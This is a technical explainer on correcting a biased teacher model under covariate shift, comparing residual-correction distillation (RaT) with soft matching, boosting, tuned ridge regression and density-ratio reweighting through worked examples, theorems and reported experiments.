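No step requires target labels. Step 2 is the most demanding because it requires refitting the model to new labels, which an analyst who receives only a vendor's predictions can't do.

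Step 4 is called a proximal update. For a list u of desired values at the target inputs x̃₁, …, x̃ₘ, define

Prox(u) = the student f that minimises (1/2η) Σⱼ (uⱼ − f(x̃ⱼ))² + Pen(f),

where Pen is the student's penalty. The whole round is then

fᵏ⁺¹ = Prox(fᵏ − ηgᵏ),

with fᵏ and gᵏ evaluated at the target inputs. If the students are straight lines without a penalty, Prox returns the line closest to the desired values. The penalty can also restrict the student to a few features, so that the final model is easy to interpret.

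The RaT estimate is a fixed point, which is a student f̂ that another round would leave unchanged:

f̂ = Prox(f̂ − ηĝ), where ĝ is the teacher's fit to the errors of f̂ itself.

At a fixed point, the correction from the predicted errors balances the pull of the penalty. The step size η cancels out, so it affects only whether and how quickly the rounds converge. If the teacher predicted the errors perfectly, the rounds would be proximal gradient descent, a standard optimisation method. They would lead to the oracle student f†, the one the analyst would fit if they knew the true mean at every target input.

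For other losses, the error in step 1 is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. In logistic regression, this is the predicted probability minus the outcome. A student that predicts a 60% risk for a patient who returns to hospital has an error of −0.4.

### The rounds in one coefficient

This example uses the one-coefficient model with the harmful shift (s = 0.25, t = 4), a teacher penalty of 0.1, no student penalty and a step size of 1. The first student predicts zero, so its errors are the labels with their signs reversed. The first round therefore gives the same student as soft matching, with a noise-free coefficient of 0.714.

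The second round starts with 0.286 of the coefficient missing. The teacher shrinks this part by the same factor as the original, so it recovers a fraction 0.714 of it, or 0.204, and the student's coefficient rises to 0.918. Each further round multiplies the missing part by λ/(s + λ) = 0.286, so after k rounds the squared bias on the target is 4 × 0.286²ᵏ.

The variance rises at the same time, because the teacher also recovers more of the noise. After k rounds it is (16/n)(1 − 0.286ᵏ)².

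| Rounds | Noise-free coefficient | Squared bias | Variance | Target error at n = 10 | At n = 100 | At n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.714 | 0.327 | 8.2/n | 1.14 | 0.408 | 0.335 |
| 2 | 0.918 | 0.0267 | 13.5/n | 1.38 | 0.162 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.977 | 0.0022 | 15.3/n | 1.53 | 0.155 | 0.0174 |
| 4 | 0.993 | 0.00018 | 15.8/n | 1.58 | 0.158 | 0.0160 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 16/n | 1.60 | 0.160 | 0.0160 |

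As the correction is repeated, the student converges to the ordinary least-squares fit, which the teacher would have produced without a penalty. With fewer than 24 source examples, this fully corrected fit has a higher target error than the single biased fit, because the biased fit's shrinkage removes more error from noise than it adds from bias. With more than 24, the corrected fit has the lower error, and the floor of 0.327 is gone.

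The best number of rounds grows slowly with sample size, from about three at n = 100 to about six at n = 10,000. Stopping at the best round makes little difference here. At n = 1,000, continuing forever gives an error less than half a per cent higher.

When there are several coefficients, the rare directions take the most rounds to correct. In the earlier example, only 5% of source patients have a diagnosis that adds 9 points, and the teacher recovers one third of what is still missing in each round. The noise-free student therefore predicts 3 points after one round, 5 after two and about 7.8 after five. Its mean squared error on the target falls from 21.6 after one round to 0.84 after five and 0.015 after ten, but the variance from this coefficient ends up nine times as large as after the first round. If only one source patient in a thousand had the diagnosis, halving the missing part would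 take about 70 rounds.

### Twicing, iterated Tikhonov regularisation and boosting

In 1977 John Tukey proposed a single round of residual correction, called "twicing", which smooths the data, smooths the residuals, and adds the two results. Twicing also works on biases that don't come from a ridge penalty. Well away from the edges of the source range, the teacher that averages all labels within 0.3 of an input overestimates f*(x) = x² by 0.03. Because this error is constant, smoothing it returns 0.03, and subtracting that leaves x². One correction therefore removes the floor of 0.0009 there. According to *L2 boosting in kernel regression* (2009), Stützle and Mittal showed in 1979 that, for evenly spaced inputs, twicing a kernel smoother is equivalent in large samples to smoothing once with a different, "higher-order" kernel.

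Mathematicians who work on inverse problems know ridge regression as Tikhonov regularisation, and they developed an iterated version that Gruber, Holzleitner and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Saturation in Density Ratio Estimation by Iterated Regularization*, credit to King and Chillingworth (1979). Each new fit minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f − fᵏ‖²,

so the penalty applies to the distance from the previous fit instead of the distance from zero. If we write f as fᵏ + h, this becomes an ordinary ridge problem for h with the residuals yᵢ − fᵏ(xᵢ) as labels. For squared error, the two methods are therefore the same. The second description makes it easier to see why the shrinkage disappears: as successive fits get closer together, the penalty has less and less effect.

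Gruber and colleagues use the iteration to counter "saturation", where a single ridge fit stops benefiting from extra smoothness in the true function beyond a certain level, even with the best penalty for each sample size. Unlike with an error floor, the error still goes to zero, but more slowly than the best achievable rate.

The closest precedent for removing an error floor is L2 boosting, which repeatedly fits a simple method to the current residuals and adds up the fits. *Boosting with the L2-Loss* (Bühlmann and Yu, 2002) analyses it for linear smoothers with a symmetric matrix. If one fit keeps a share *a* of the signal along an eigenvector of that matrix, *k* fits keep 1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ. The squared bias falls exponentially with the number of rounds, while the variance rises in ever smaller steps towards the noise variance.

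Bühlmann and Yu also prove that boosting can reach the minimax rate using a smoothing spline (a close relative of kernel ridge regression) with a fixed penalty, but the number of rounds must grow with the sample size. For functions with a bounded average squared slope, it grows as n^(2/3), which is about 100 rounds at n = 1,000 and 10,000 at n = 1,000,000, ignoring constants. Their result showed long before RaT that repeated residual fitting can remove the floor of a fixed penalty. However, they measure error at the labelled inputs, where there is no covariate shift.

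Prediction at new inputs is harder, even without a shift. In *Boosted Kernel Ridge Regression*, Lin, Lei and Zhou (2019) start from a large penalty and choose the number of rounds with a stopping rule. As the number of rounds grows, their bound on the bias still falls exponentially, but their bound on the variance at new inputs keeps growing. Their theorem on optimal rates lets the penalty shrink with n, so it does not cover a teacher whose penalty is fixed. The first fit takes on the order of n³ operations, but each later round takes only on the order of n² because it reuses the main matrix calculation.

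*Recursive bias estimation for multivariate regression smoothers* (2011) reports that, in experiments with 50 to 800 examples, a repeatedly corrected smoother had significantly lower prediction error than the same smoother tuned to an optimal amount of smoothing.

### How RaT differs from boosting

A boosted predictor is a sum of teacher fits and becomes more complex with every round. If the teacher keeps at least a small share of the signal in every direction, unlimited boosting reproduces each training label exactly, including its noise. Cornillon, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber (2008) show this in *Recursive Bias Estimation and L2 Boosting*, using 50 noisy points from a sine wave and a smoother so wide that its first fit is almost flat. The fitted curve was very close to the sine wave after 500 rounds but had deteriorated after 100,000, so anyone who uses boosting has to decide when to stop.

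RaT fits a new student in every round, so the final model belongs to the same class as the first one, however many rounds there are. The student's penalty γ then controls the noise, and the analyst can run the method until it settles. (In the one-coefficient example, student and teacher are both lines through the origin and the student has no penalty, so RaT and boosting coincide.)

The student's penalty plays a different role in RaT than in soft matching. In the one-coefficient model with unlimited source data, the RaT fixed point has the coefficient

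t/(t + γ(s + λ)/s).

The RaT student learns what a ridge student would learn from true target labels with a penalty of γ(s + λ)/s instead of γ. The teacher's bias makes the penalty 1.4 times as strong and has no other effect. With γ = 0.1, the target error is 0.0046 for RaT and 0.368 for soft matching. Reducing γ to 0.01 lowers the error to 0.00005 for RaT but only to 0.331 for soft matching, because the teacher's shrinkage remains.

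A similar formula holds for kernel students and any teacher that is linear in the labels. In the notation of the exact formula for soft matching, if y is the list of source labels, the student's weights are

- (K + mγI)⁻¹Ty for soft matching
- (A + mγI)⁻¹Ty for RaT.

K contains the values of the student's kernel functions at the target inputs, and A contains the teacher's estimates of those values after fitting the same functions on the source. Soft matching treats the teacher's output Ty as the truth, while RaT solves for the student whose values would produce Ty when passed through the same teacher. The analyst can compute A without access to the teacher's internals by running the teacher once on each of the m kernel functions, and then needs no rounds of correction.

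### What the guarantees say

Theorem 1 of Yamamoto and Wainwright applies to any fixed point, whatever the type of teacher. For squared error, it states that

average of (f̂ − f†)² ≤ average of (f̂ − f†) × (true error − predicted error),

where both averages run over the observed target inputs. The true error is f̂ − f*, and the predicted error is the teacher's fit to the source errors of f̂. It follows that RaT is close to the oracle student whenever the teacher predicts the errors of the final student accurately. The teacher's accuracy in earlier rounds doesn't matter.

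The same inequality holds for soft matching if the "predicted error" is defined as the student's prediction minus the pseudo-label. In the one-coefficient model with γ = 0.1 and unlimited source data, the upper bound on the squared distance from the oracle student is 0.00036 for RaT and 0.319 for soft matching. The actual squared distances are 0.00036 and 0.311, so the bound is nearly exact in both cases.

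The theorem assumes that the penalised target loss is convex in the student's predictions. Squared error and logistic loss are convex, but the student class must be convex too, which means that for any two students, some student in the class must predict the average of their predictions. The class of neural networks of a fixed size is generally not convex. According to Yamamoto and Wainwright, the first part of their theorem needs convexity only along the line between f̂ and f†, but that is also hard to check when f† is unknown.

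Corollary 1 separates bias from noise. Write B²(h) for the mean squared gap, at the target inputs, between a function h and the teacher's average fit to h. For each method, the squared distance from the oracle student is at most a noise term plus

- B²(f*) for soft matching
- B²(f̂ − f*) for RaT.

Soft matching therefore incurs the teacher's bias on the whole true function, while RaT incurs it only on the student's remaining error. That error combines the distance from f̂ to the oracle student with the part of f* that the oracle student misses, which Yamamoto and Wainwright call misspecification. They describe the RaT bias as depending on misspecification alone, but the distance to the oracle student also appears in their definition. The student's error is therefore on both sides of the bound, which guarantees little until a further argument shows that the error on the right is smaller.

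In the one-coefficient model without a student penalty, there is no misspecification, and the teacher misses 28.6% of any error. The squared distance D from the oracle student then satisfies D ≤ noise + 0.082D, so D is at most 1.09 times the noise term. If the teacher missed the whole error, the inequality would be D ≤ noise + D, which holds for any student and so puts no limit on D.

### When the rounds converge

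Whether repeated correction reaches its fixed point depends on the step size η. In the one-coefficient model, each round multiplies the missing part by 1 − 0.714η, so a step of 1.4 finishes in one round and a step above 2.8 makes the error grow. With several coefficients, no single step is best for all of them because the teacher recovers a different share of each.

Theorem 3 gives general conditions. Let d be the difference between the current student and a fixed point at the target inputs, and let δ be the resulting difference in the teacher's predicted errors. For some positive constants β and μ and a tolerance ε, the conditions are

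- co-coercivity: average of dδ ≥ (average of δ² − ε²)/β
- monotonicity: average of dδ ≥ μ(average of d² − ε²).

Co-coercivity means roughly that the predicted errors move in the same direction as the student's predictions, but not too far. Monotonicity means the errors move far enough to be useful. Both hold in the one-coefficient model with β = μ = 0.714 and no tolerance.

The defect measures progress and is the change that one more round would make to the student. Under co-coercivity alone, with a step of 1/β, the smallest mean squared defect up to round K is at most 2D₀/(K + 1) + 4ε²/β², where D₀ is the initial mean squared distance from the fixed point. If monotonicity also holds, a step of μ/β² gives the bound 2(1 − μ²/β²)ᴷD₀ + 8ε², whose first term shrinks much faster as K grows. In the one-coefficient model, this step is 1.4 and the first term is zero after one round, which agrees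 with the direct calculation.

The defect, meaning the size of the last change, can be misleadingly small when the step size η is small. Stopping early adds the defect divided by η to the bound in Theorem 1. With η = 0.1, a defect of 0.01 therefore counts as an error of 0.1 in the teacher's correction.

Yamamoto and Wainwright assume these conditions for neural teachers without checking them. They plot a shrinking defect for three such teachers but don't estimate β, μ or ε. They argue that the conditions should hold approximately if the teacher's predicted errors are close to the true ones, and they leave a detailed study for future work. That argument is weakest for strongly biased teachers, with which an analyst would most want to use RaT. Training a network twice on the same errors can also give two different fits, which puts a lower limit on the tolerance.

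Even simple teachers can violate the conditions. Suppose that f* is a wave that repeats every 0.4 units, and that the teacher averages all labels within 0.3 of an input, as it did when a single correction recovered x² perfectly. Each average covers one and a half waves. The full wave cancels, and the remaining half has the opposite sign to f* at that input. The teacher therefore returns −0.21 times the wave, so each correction with a step of 1 increases the error by 21%. After ten rounds, the error is almost seven times as large as at the start.

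Cornillon and colleagues prove that boosting diverges for nearest-neighbour averages under certain arrangements of the inputs. In their example with ten neighbours, the fitted curve was far from the truth within five rounds. Noisy labels contain waves of every length, so the fit can diverge even if f* has no short waves. Refitting a smooth student in every round can suppress short waves, but only if the student is smooth enough to exclude them.

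### Errors that leave nothing to correct

Repeated residual correction can recover error that the teacher shrinks when fitted to it, but not error that the teacher fits as zero. In the straight-line example, f*(x) = x², and an unpenalised linear teacher fitted to the source approaches 2x − 2/3. The remaining errors follow a curve from which least squares has already removed any straight-line trend, so a linear teacher fitted to them returns zero everywhere. With a linear student, RaT therefore stops after the first round, and the target error stays at 4/45.

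More generally, Bühlmann and Yu prove that boosting has no effect on projections, which are linear methods that leave their own fitted values unchanged when they fit them again. Besides least squares, Cornillon and colleagues list bin smoothers (which predict the average label in each of several fixed intervals) and regression splines as examples. The estimated bias of a projection is always zero, whatever its actual bias.

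Adding a ridge penalty to the linear teacher would not change the final result. The teacher's first fit would be a flatter line, but repeated correction would bring it to 2x − 2/3. This would remove the error due to the penalty and leave the 4/45 due to the curvature.

A richer student doesn't help by itself either. If the student can be any quadratic but starts from zero, and the teacher is still linear, every correction is a straight line, so the student again ends at 2x − 2/3. The correct function x² is also a fixed point, because its errors contain only noise, but the corrections don't lead the student there. Theorem 1 holds at both fixed points, but at 2x − 2/3 it only bounds the student's error by itself.

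A richer teacher helps. If the teacher can fit quadratics, even with a fixed penalty, repeated correction brings a linear student to the best line for the target, where the error floor is only 1/180. A quadratic student can then remove the remaining error.

Teachers that adapt to the labels fall in between. Suppose f*(x) = x, with inputs spread evenly over [0, 1], and the teacher predicts one constant on each side of a split. If the split is always at 0.5, the first fit leaves an error of 1/48 and later rounds change nothing. If the teacher can choose a new split for each fit, the second split falls near 0.19 or 0.81 and removes about 27% of the remaining error. The error caused by a tree's depth limit can therefore be permanent when the splits are fixed but correctable when the tree chooses new ones each round. The analyst can also change the type of teacher between rounds. For example,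 Cornillon and colleagues mention starting with a running mean and using a smoothing spline for the first correction.

No choice of teacher helps when the student's errors on the source data carry no information about its errors on the target data. If an input direction never varies in the source, the ridge teacher recovers none of the error in that direction in any round. If the student copies its prediction from the nearest of ten observed target inputs, the calculation never includes its error between those inputs. If home visits reduce the readmission risk from 30% in the source to 20% in the target, a student that predicts 30% has no average error on the source patients, so RaT leaves its prediction at 30%.

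## How strong is the evidence that residual correction removes the floor?

In the one-coefficient model, a few lines of algebra show that RaT removes the floor of a fixed ridge teacher. For models with many coefficients, Yamamoto and Wainwright offer a theorem, three sets of simulations and an experiment with photographs. The theorem supports this claim for a ridge teacher with a fixed penalty. But in the theorem's setting, an analyst who can choose the teacher's penalty gets the same rate without correction.

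### What Theorem 2 states

Theorem 2 of the March 2026 paper assumes that teacher and student both use kernel ridge regression with the same kernel, and that f* belongs to the kernel's function class. The source and target inputs have the same principal directions, numbered from most to least variation. The second moment in direction k is proportional to k^(−2α) in the source and k^(−2β) in the target, so a larger exponent means less variation in the minor directions. Both α and β are greater than 1/2, and β is less than α + 1/2.

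Let R be an upper limit on the size of f*, and σ² the noise variance. Suppose the teacher keeps the same penalty λ > 0 at every sample size, and n is at least λ^(−1−1/(2α)). Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that there are a kernel and a set of source and target inputs with these properties:

- **Soft matching:** for some true function, the expected target error is at least c₁R² for every student penalty γ, where c₁ is positive and does not depend on n.
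- **RaT:** with a suitable γ, the expected target error is at most c₀R²(σ²/(nR²))^(2β/(2α+1)) for every true function of size up to R.
- **Any method:** with as many target inputs as source examples, no method that uses the same data can have a worst-case error of a smaller order than RaT's.

With σ and R fixed, the RaT error falls as n^(−2β/(2α+1)), which is the minimax rate. Soft matching with the same teacher has a worst-case error that stays constant as n grows. Knowing the true function when choosing the student penalty γ wouldn't help, because the same worst case applies to every value of γ.

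### Helpful and harmful shift

The rate depends on both exponents, so covariate shift can slow learning or speed it up. The table compares three targets when α = 1, omitting constants.

| β | Shift | RaT error with n source labels | Error with n target labels | Target labels worth 10,000 source labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Harmful | n^(−1/2) | n^(−3/5) | 2,200 |
| 1 | None | n^(−2/3) | n^(−2/3) | 10,000 |
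| 1.25 | Helpful | n^(−5/6) | n^(−5/7) | 46,000 |

With β = 0.75, the target varies more than the source in the minor directions, by a factor that grows as √k. Source labels give little information about those directions, so labelled target data would be more useful. With β = 1.25, the source varies more than the target in the minor directions. Each source label therefore gives more information about them than a target label would, and errors in those directions add less to the target error.

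### Why both halves of the proof work

The source and target share their principal directions, so each direction is a separate one-coefficient problem. As before, sₖ and tₖ are the source and target second moments in direction k.

Under soft matching, the student's penalty can only add to the teacher's bias, so the total squared bias is at least the teacher's floor, which is a sum of one-coefficient floors. This sum doesn't depend on γ or shrink as n grows, and it is positive for any f* that is not zero on the target. It reaches its largest value, the constant c₁, when f* lies entirely in the direction with the largest tₖ(λ/(sₖ + λ))². With sₖ = tₖ = k⁻² and λ = 0.1, that is the third direction and c₁ is 0.025, while a function that lies entirely in the first direction has a floor of 0.008.

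The RaT student recovers a share aₖ/(aₖ + γ) of the true coefficient, where aₖ = tₖsₖ/(sₖ + λ). The teacher's penalty makes aₖ smaller but never zero, so a small enough γ recovers nearly all of the coefficient. A smaller γ also lets in more noise. To balance the two, let M be the number of directions in which the student recovers at least half of the coefficient:

- The squared bias is of order M^(−2β), which is the target variation in the first direction that the student mostly misses.
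- The variance is of order M^(2α−2β+1)/n, because each recovered direction adds noise in proportion to tₖ/(nsₖ).

The two are equal at M = n^(1/(2α+1)), which gives the rate in the theorem. With α = 1 and n = 10,000, M is about 22. A teacher with a penalty of 0.1 recovers at least half of the coefficient in only three directions.

One step of the published proof has an inequality backwards for directions in which sₖ is larger than λ. The theorem's condition on n still keeps the bias in those directions small, so the conclusion holds.

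To show that no method can do better, Yamamoto and Wainwright consider truths that differ only in the signs of the first M coefficients. They make each coefficient so small that the noise hides its sign, so any method gets a fixed share of the signs wrong on average. The resulting errors add up to the same order as RaT's error.

### A tuned teacher reaches the same rate

Theorem 2 holds the penalty λ fixed, so it doesn't compare RaT with a teacher whose λ shrinks as n grows. The comparison below is a calculation from the formulas in the proof, and Yamamoto and Wainwright don't state it.

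Suppose the analyst fits kernel ridge regression once to the source labels, with penalty λₙ, and uses it directly on the target. For the worst truth, its target error is

R² maxₖ tₖ(λₙ/(sₖ + λₙ))² + (σ²/n) Σₖ tₖsₖ/(sₖ + λₙ)².

Let M be the number of directions in which sₖ is larger than λₙ, so that λₙ is of order M^(−2α). The squared bias is largest near direction M, where it is of order M^(−2β). Each direction before M adds about tₖ/sₖ to the sum in the variance, and the later directions together add at most the same order as the earlier ones combined. The variance is therefore of order M^(2α−2β+1)/n.

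These are the same two expressions as for RaT, so the same M balances them. The best penalty is of order n^(−2α/(2α+1)) and gives a target error of order n^(−2β/(2α+1)). A student that copies this teacher with a negligible penalty of its own converges at the same rate, so soft matching has no floor either. When α = β = 1, the best penalty is of order n^(−2/3), which Wang also gives as the optimal order without covariate shift.

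The next table gives the worst-case errors from these formulas when sₖ = tₖ = k⁻² and R = σ² = 1. Soft matching has no student penalty, RaT uses the γ from the theorem, and the tuned fit has a penalty of n^(−2/3).

| Source labels | Soft matching, λ = 0.1 | RaT, λ = 0.1 | Single ridge fit, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.0024 | 0.0022 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025 | 0.00012 | 0.00010 |

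RaT removes the floor and comes close to the tuned fit but doesn't beat it. This is consistent with the theorem's condition on n, which is equivalent to λ ≥ n^(−2α/(2α+1)). The theorem therefore begins to apply at about the sample size where the teacher's penalty becomes too large, which is n = 32 for λ = 0.1 and α = 1.

The calculation also covers harmful shifts outside Ma and colleagues' guarantee for unweighted ridge regression. Their guarantee requires a bounded density ratio, which would also bound tₖ/sₖ, but with α = 1 and β = 0.75, tₖ/sₖ grows without limit.

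Theorem 2 also describes an unusually easy setting for tuning. The order of the best penalty doesn't depend on β, so a penalty that suits the source also suits every target the theorem allows, up to a constant factor. But in Wang's example of a target concentrated at a single point, no single penalty suits both that target and an evenly spread one. In that example, source and target don't share principal directions, and the biases from many source directions add up at the same point.

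### Which analysts would need RaT?

The separation between RaT and soft matching matters when the analyst can refit the teacher to new labels but can't retune it. Yamamoto and Wainwright have this case in mind and treat the teacher as a black box that takes labelled examples and returns predictions. The fixed penalty in Theorem 2 represents any lasting bias in such a teacher, and they compare it to the bias of a neural network with very few hidden units. If the network's size can't change, correcting the student may be the only option.

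If the analyst can only query the teacher, RaT is unavailable. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* studies this case for ridge regression. Its method trains a student on the teacher's predictions at fresh inputs, then combines the two models' predictions with weights that sum to 1 and may be negative. With the best weights, the combination has a lower error than the teacher for almost every pair of penalties.

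The difficulty is finding the weights. In the one-coefficient model with the harmful shift, the teacher's noise-free coefficient is 0.714, and a student with a penalty of 0.1 has 0.697. A weight of 17.4 on the teacher and −16.4 on the student gives the true coefficient of 1. But if the true coefficient were 0.714, the two models would make the same predictions as before, and the right weights would be 1 and 0. The paper proves that the teacher's outputs and unlabelled inputs can't identify the best weights, but a small labelled sample can. Its guarantee is for error on the teacher's training distribution, so it does not directly cover a shifted target.

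### How far the theorem reaches

Theorem 2 holds for a suitably chosen kernel and design, not for every problem. The arguments for soft matching and RaT apply to any design with shared principal directions and the stated exponents. The argument that no method can do better uses one artificial design, in which each source input lies in its own direction and the features change with n. That argument therefore does not establish the minimax rate for a fixed pair of populations.

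The samples themselves must share principal directions, which two random samples almost never do exactly, even if their populations do. This assumption matters more for the rate than for removing the floor. Whether or not the directions are shared, with a finite number of features that vary in every direction in both samples, the exact formula for RaT approaches ordinary least squares as γ goes to zero, which has no floor when the model contains f*. Soft matching could avoid its floor only for exceptional choices of f*, because a single student penalty would have to cancel the teacher's bias in every direction at once.

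Yamamoto and Wainwright also list c₁ among the theorem's universal constants, but their proof shows that it depends on λ. It falls in proportion to λ^(β/α) as λ goes to zero. Without shift it is about λ/4, so a fixed penalty of 0.001 gives a worst-case floor of only 0.00025 when R is 1. At 10,000 source labels, even the tuned fit in the table has an error almost nine times as large, so the analyst wouldn't notice the floor.

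The last difficulty is the student's penalty. The theorem uses

γ = (1/λ)(σ²/(nR²))^(2(α+β)/(2α+1)),

which involves the noise level, the size of f*, both exponents and the teacher's penalty. The analyst can estimate the exponents from the inputs if the kernel is known, but a black-box teacher may not reveal λ, and nobody knows R in advance. A rough choice may be good enough. In the example from the table, with n = 10,000, a γ that is ten times too large or too small raises the worst-case error by 30 to 40%. But γ still has to shrink as n grows.

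RaT also lacks a way to choose γ without target labels. Wang's selection method might help, but it needs pseudo-labels from a model with little bias, which a fixed teacher can't provide in a single fit. Boosting the teacher for enough rounds could produce such a model, but the analyst would then already have a less biased predictor than the original teacher.

### Simulations that increase the source sample

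Yamamoto and Wainwright ran three sets of simulations in which n grows and the teacher stays limited. These test the floor directly.

The set closest to the theorem uses a single input that is standard normal in the target. In the source, the input is also normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1. Both models use the same finite set of Hermite polynomials (a standard family suited to normal inputs) as features. The exponents α and β come from the simulated inputs, whose variation follows a power law only approximately. In all three cases, RaT's median error fell at about the predicted rate, while soft matching's error levelled off.

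With a standard deviation of 1.0 there is no covariate shift, and the narrower source is close to the target. The mean square of the density ratio over the narrower source's inputs is about 1.03, compared with 1 for identical distributions. With the wider source, RaT improved faster than either n^(−2α/(2α+1)) or n^(−2β/(2β+1)), the usual rates for problems that have only one of the exponents. The theorem predicts this benefit from the shift.

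Another set of experiments drops the theorem's assumptions about principal directions and exponents. Target inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and source inputs follow a Beta(a, 1) distribution with a = 0.2, 1 or 2. With a = 0.2, only 13% of source inputs fall in the upper half of the interval. With a = 2, only 1% fall in the lowest tenth. Teacher and student both use Laplace kernels, in which similarity falls exponentially with distance. The teacher's kernel is wider, so it represents fine detail less easily. RaT kept improving in every configuration, while soft matching levelled off.

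The plots for this set show each error curve divided by its own value at the smallest sample size, so they reveal which curves flatten but not which method has the lower error at a given n. At small sample sizes, RaT's extra variance could make soft matching the better choice, as it was in the one-coefficient example with fewer than 24 source labels.

The remaining set uses small neural networks with one hidden layer. The teacher has two hidden units, and the student has an adjustable number. However, the results caption describes the teacher as a regression stump, a model with a single split, so it is unclear which teacher produced the curves. The source inputs again follow a shifted Beta distribution. Soft matching levelled off at a much higher error than RaT, which continued to improve. This is useful evidence because Theorem 2 covers only kernel ridge regression.

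RaT plausibly succeeds here because a two-unit network can move its bends with each refit to the current errors, so several rounds can build a shape that no single fit can represent. If so, the result may not carry over to a teacher whose bends are fixed, just as a tree with fixed splits can't correct its own error.

All three comparisons are between RaT and soft matching with the same limited teacher. They show that correction beats copying as n grows, but they don't compare RaT with a teacher with a smaller penalty, a narrower kernel or more hidden units. The calculation above suggests that such a teacher could do as well as RaT.

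### The experiment with photographs

The experiment on real data uses ImageNette, a collection of 13,394 photographs in ten easily distinguished classes, such as French horns and gas pumps. Yamamoto and Wainwright took ResNet18, an image network trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, and fine-tuned its last two layers on ImageNette, reaching about 98% accuracy. They then reduced the network's 512 final features for each image to the top 40 principal components and gave these to both teacher and student.

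Yamamoto and Wainwright created the shift by corrupting the target images at five levels of severity. They report results for two of the 15 available types of corruption, pixelation and elastic blur, which they describe as representative. The teachers were neural networks with either 4 or 16 units in the first hidden layer and 32 in the second. A teacher with only 4 units in the first layer has to compress the 40 inputs severely, which gives it a strong bias. The student was an ordinary ten-class logistic regression. They repeated the comparison over 100 random splits of the images, with 70% for training.

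The comparison used cross-entropy (log-loss for several classes) on corrupted validation images. Soft matching had a slightly lower loss at low levels of corruption, but RaT did better at high levels. With pixelation, RaT did better for both teachers, and with elastic blur its advantage was much larger for the teacher with 4 units than for the one with 16.

One would expect this pattern if the teacher's bias matters more on badly corrupted images, and the results show that RaT can help on real features. But the experiment doesn't test for an error floor. It varied the corruption and kept the number of labelled images at about 9,400, so it can't show whether either method would stop improving with more labels.

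The covariate-shift assumption is also doubtful here. The teacher and student use only the 40 features, and a blurred French horn may have the same features as a clear image of something else. The label for a given set of features would then differ between source and target, which residual correction can't fix. RaT may have performed better despite this problem, but the experiment can't separate the teacher's bias from a changed relationship between features and labels.

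### Later work

Two papers from later in 2026 build on RaT without repeating its experiments. In the paper on TILT, Yamamoto and Wainwright cite RaT as related work but don't include it in their comparisons. One of their simulations is still relevant to the tuned-teacher objection. The target inputs are uniform on [0, 1]. A share 1/L of the source inputs comes from the same distribution, and the rest are exactly 0, where every candidate function equals zero, so labels there can't help distinguish between candidates.

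An ordinary least-squares fit to the source, with a number of features that grew with n/L, had a target error proportional to L·n^(−4/5). Letting the model grow with the data thus removed the floor without any correction for the shift, but it didn't use the source labels as efficiently as possible. TILT's error was proportional to (n/L)^(−4/5), which increases more slowly with L. At L = 100, the shift multiplies the error by 100 for the ordinary fit and by about 40 for TILT. TILT had an advantage in this comparison because its settings were chosen with knowledge of the truth.

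Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Iterative Calibration and Learning*, prove a similar separation for language models. In their setting, an analyst has source and target questions, and a verifier that scores answers to the source questions only. The analyst wants to train a student that answers the target questions well without moving too far from a pretrained reference model.

Their method, IterCaL, keeps the teacher frozen but adjusts a separate copy of it. In each round, the teacher answers a random source question, and the algorithm cuts the answer off at a random point. The student proposes an alternative next token (a word or part of a word). The reference model chooses either the student's token or the teacher's, then completes the answer, and the verifier scores it. The algorithm uses the score to adjust the copy, then trains the student towards the copy's predictions on the target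 questions.

Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi prove that the student approaches the best student in its class as the number of rounds grows. They also construct a case in which the teacher is better than every possible student, yet a student that imitates the original teacher stays a positive distance from the best student, however strong the penalty that ties it to the reference model. Imitation fails there because the student that most closely resembles the teacher isn't the best one.

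The result supports the general idea that source feedback can correct errors that imitation would pass on, but it relies on assumptions that make the correction possible from the start. Some setting of the adjustable copy must be exactly right for every source and target question, and the source comparisons must provide information about all of the copy's parameters. In IterCaL, the bias lies in the teacher's initial parameters, which the scores can correct. A fixed ridge penalty instead biases every new fit, including each fit to the student's errors, so IterCaL is closer to retuning the teacher than to RaT. The main sections of the paper contain proofs but no experiments.

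## What does reweighting the source data change?

Reweighting makes source examples that are typical of the target count for more in the fit. It works well against the error of a model that is too simple, because such a model can be accurate only for some inputs and the weights determine which ones. It is less reliable against the error from a fixed penalty, where it lowers the floor under some shifts and raises it under others.

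### The density-ratio identity

Let p and q be the densities of the source and target inputs, and let R(x) be the mean squared gap between f(x) and the labels at input x. The average of R over the target is

∫ R(x) q(x) dx = ∫ R(x) (q(x)/p(x)) p(x) dx.

The right-hand side is an average over the source in which each input x has weight r(x) = q(x)/p(x). The analyst can therefore estimate the target risk without target labels by averaging r(xᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² over the source sample. The identity requires R to be the same in both populations, which covariate shift guarantees, and p to be positive wherever q is.

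In the straight-line example (f*(x) = x², with source inputs on [0, 2] and target inputs on [1, 2]), the density ratio is 2 on [1, 2] and 0 elsewhere. Weighted least squares then approaches 3x − 13/6, the best line for the target, and the target error falls from 4/45 to 1/180.

These weights discard half of the source data. If the true function were a straight line, neither fit would have any bias, and weighting would double the large-sample target error from 2σ²/n to 4σ²/n. For x² with a noise variance of 1, the reduction in bias outweighs the added variance once there are more than a few dozen examples.

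Whether weighting helps therefore depends mostly on whether the model can represent f*. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and Kanagawa, 2023) shows that even kernel ridge regression needs the weights to reach the best approximation for the target when f* lies outside the kernel's function class. Ma and colleagues showed that tuned ridge regression does not need the weights when f* lies inside that class and the density ratio is bounded. *Spectral Algorithms under Covariate Shift* (2025) extends this result to a family of methods that also includes gradient descent with early stopping.

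### Weighted ridge regression still has a floor

In the one-coefficient model, weighting replaces the source second moment s with the target second moment t, because the average of r(x)x² over the source equals the average of x² over the target. The noise-free coefficient becomes t/(t + λ), and the floor becomes

t(λ/(t + λ))².

With the harmful shift (s = 0.25, t = 4) and λ = 0.1, reweighting raises the coefficient from 0.714 to 0.976 and lowers the floor from 0.327 to 0.0024, the same values as with labelled target data.

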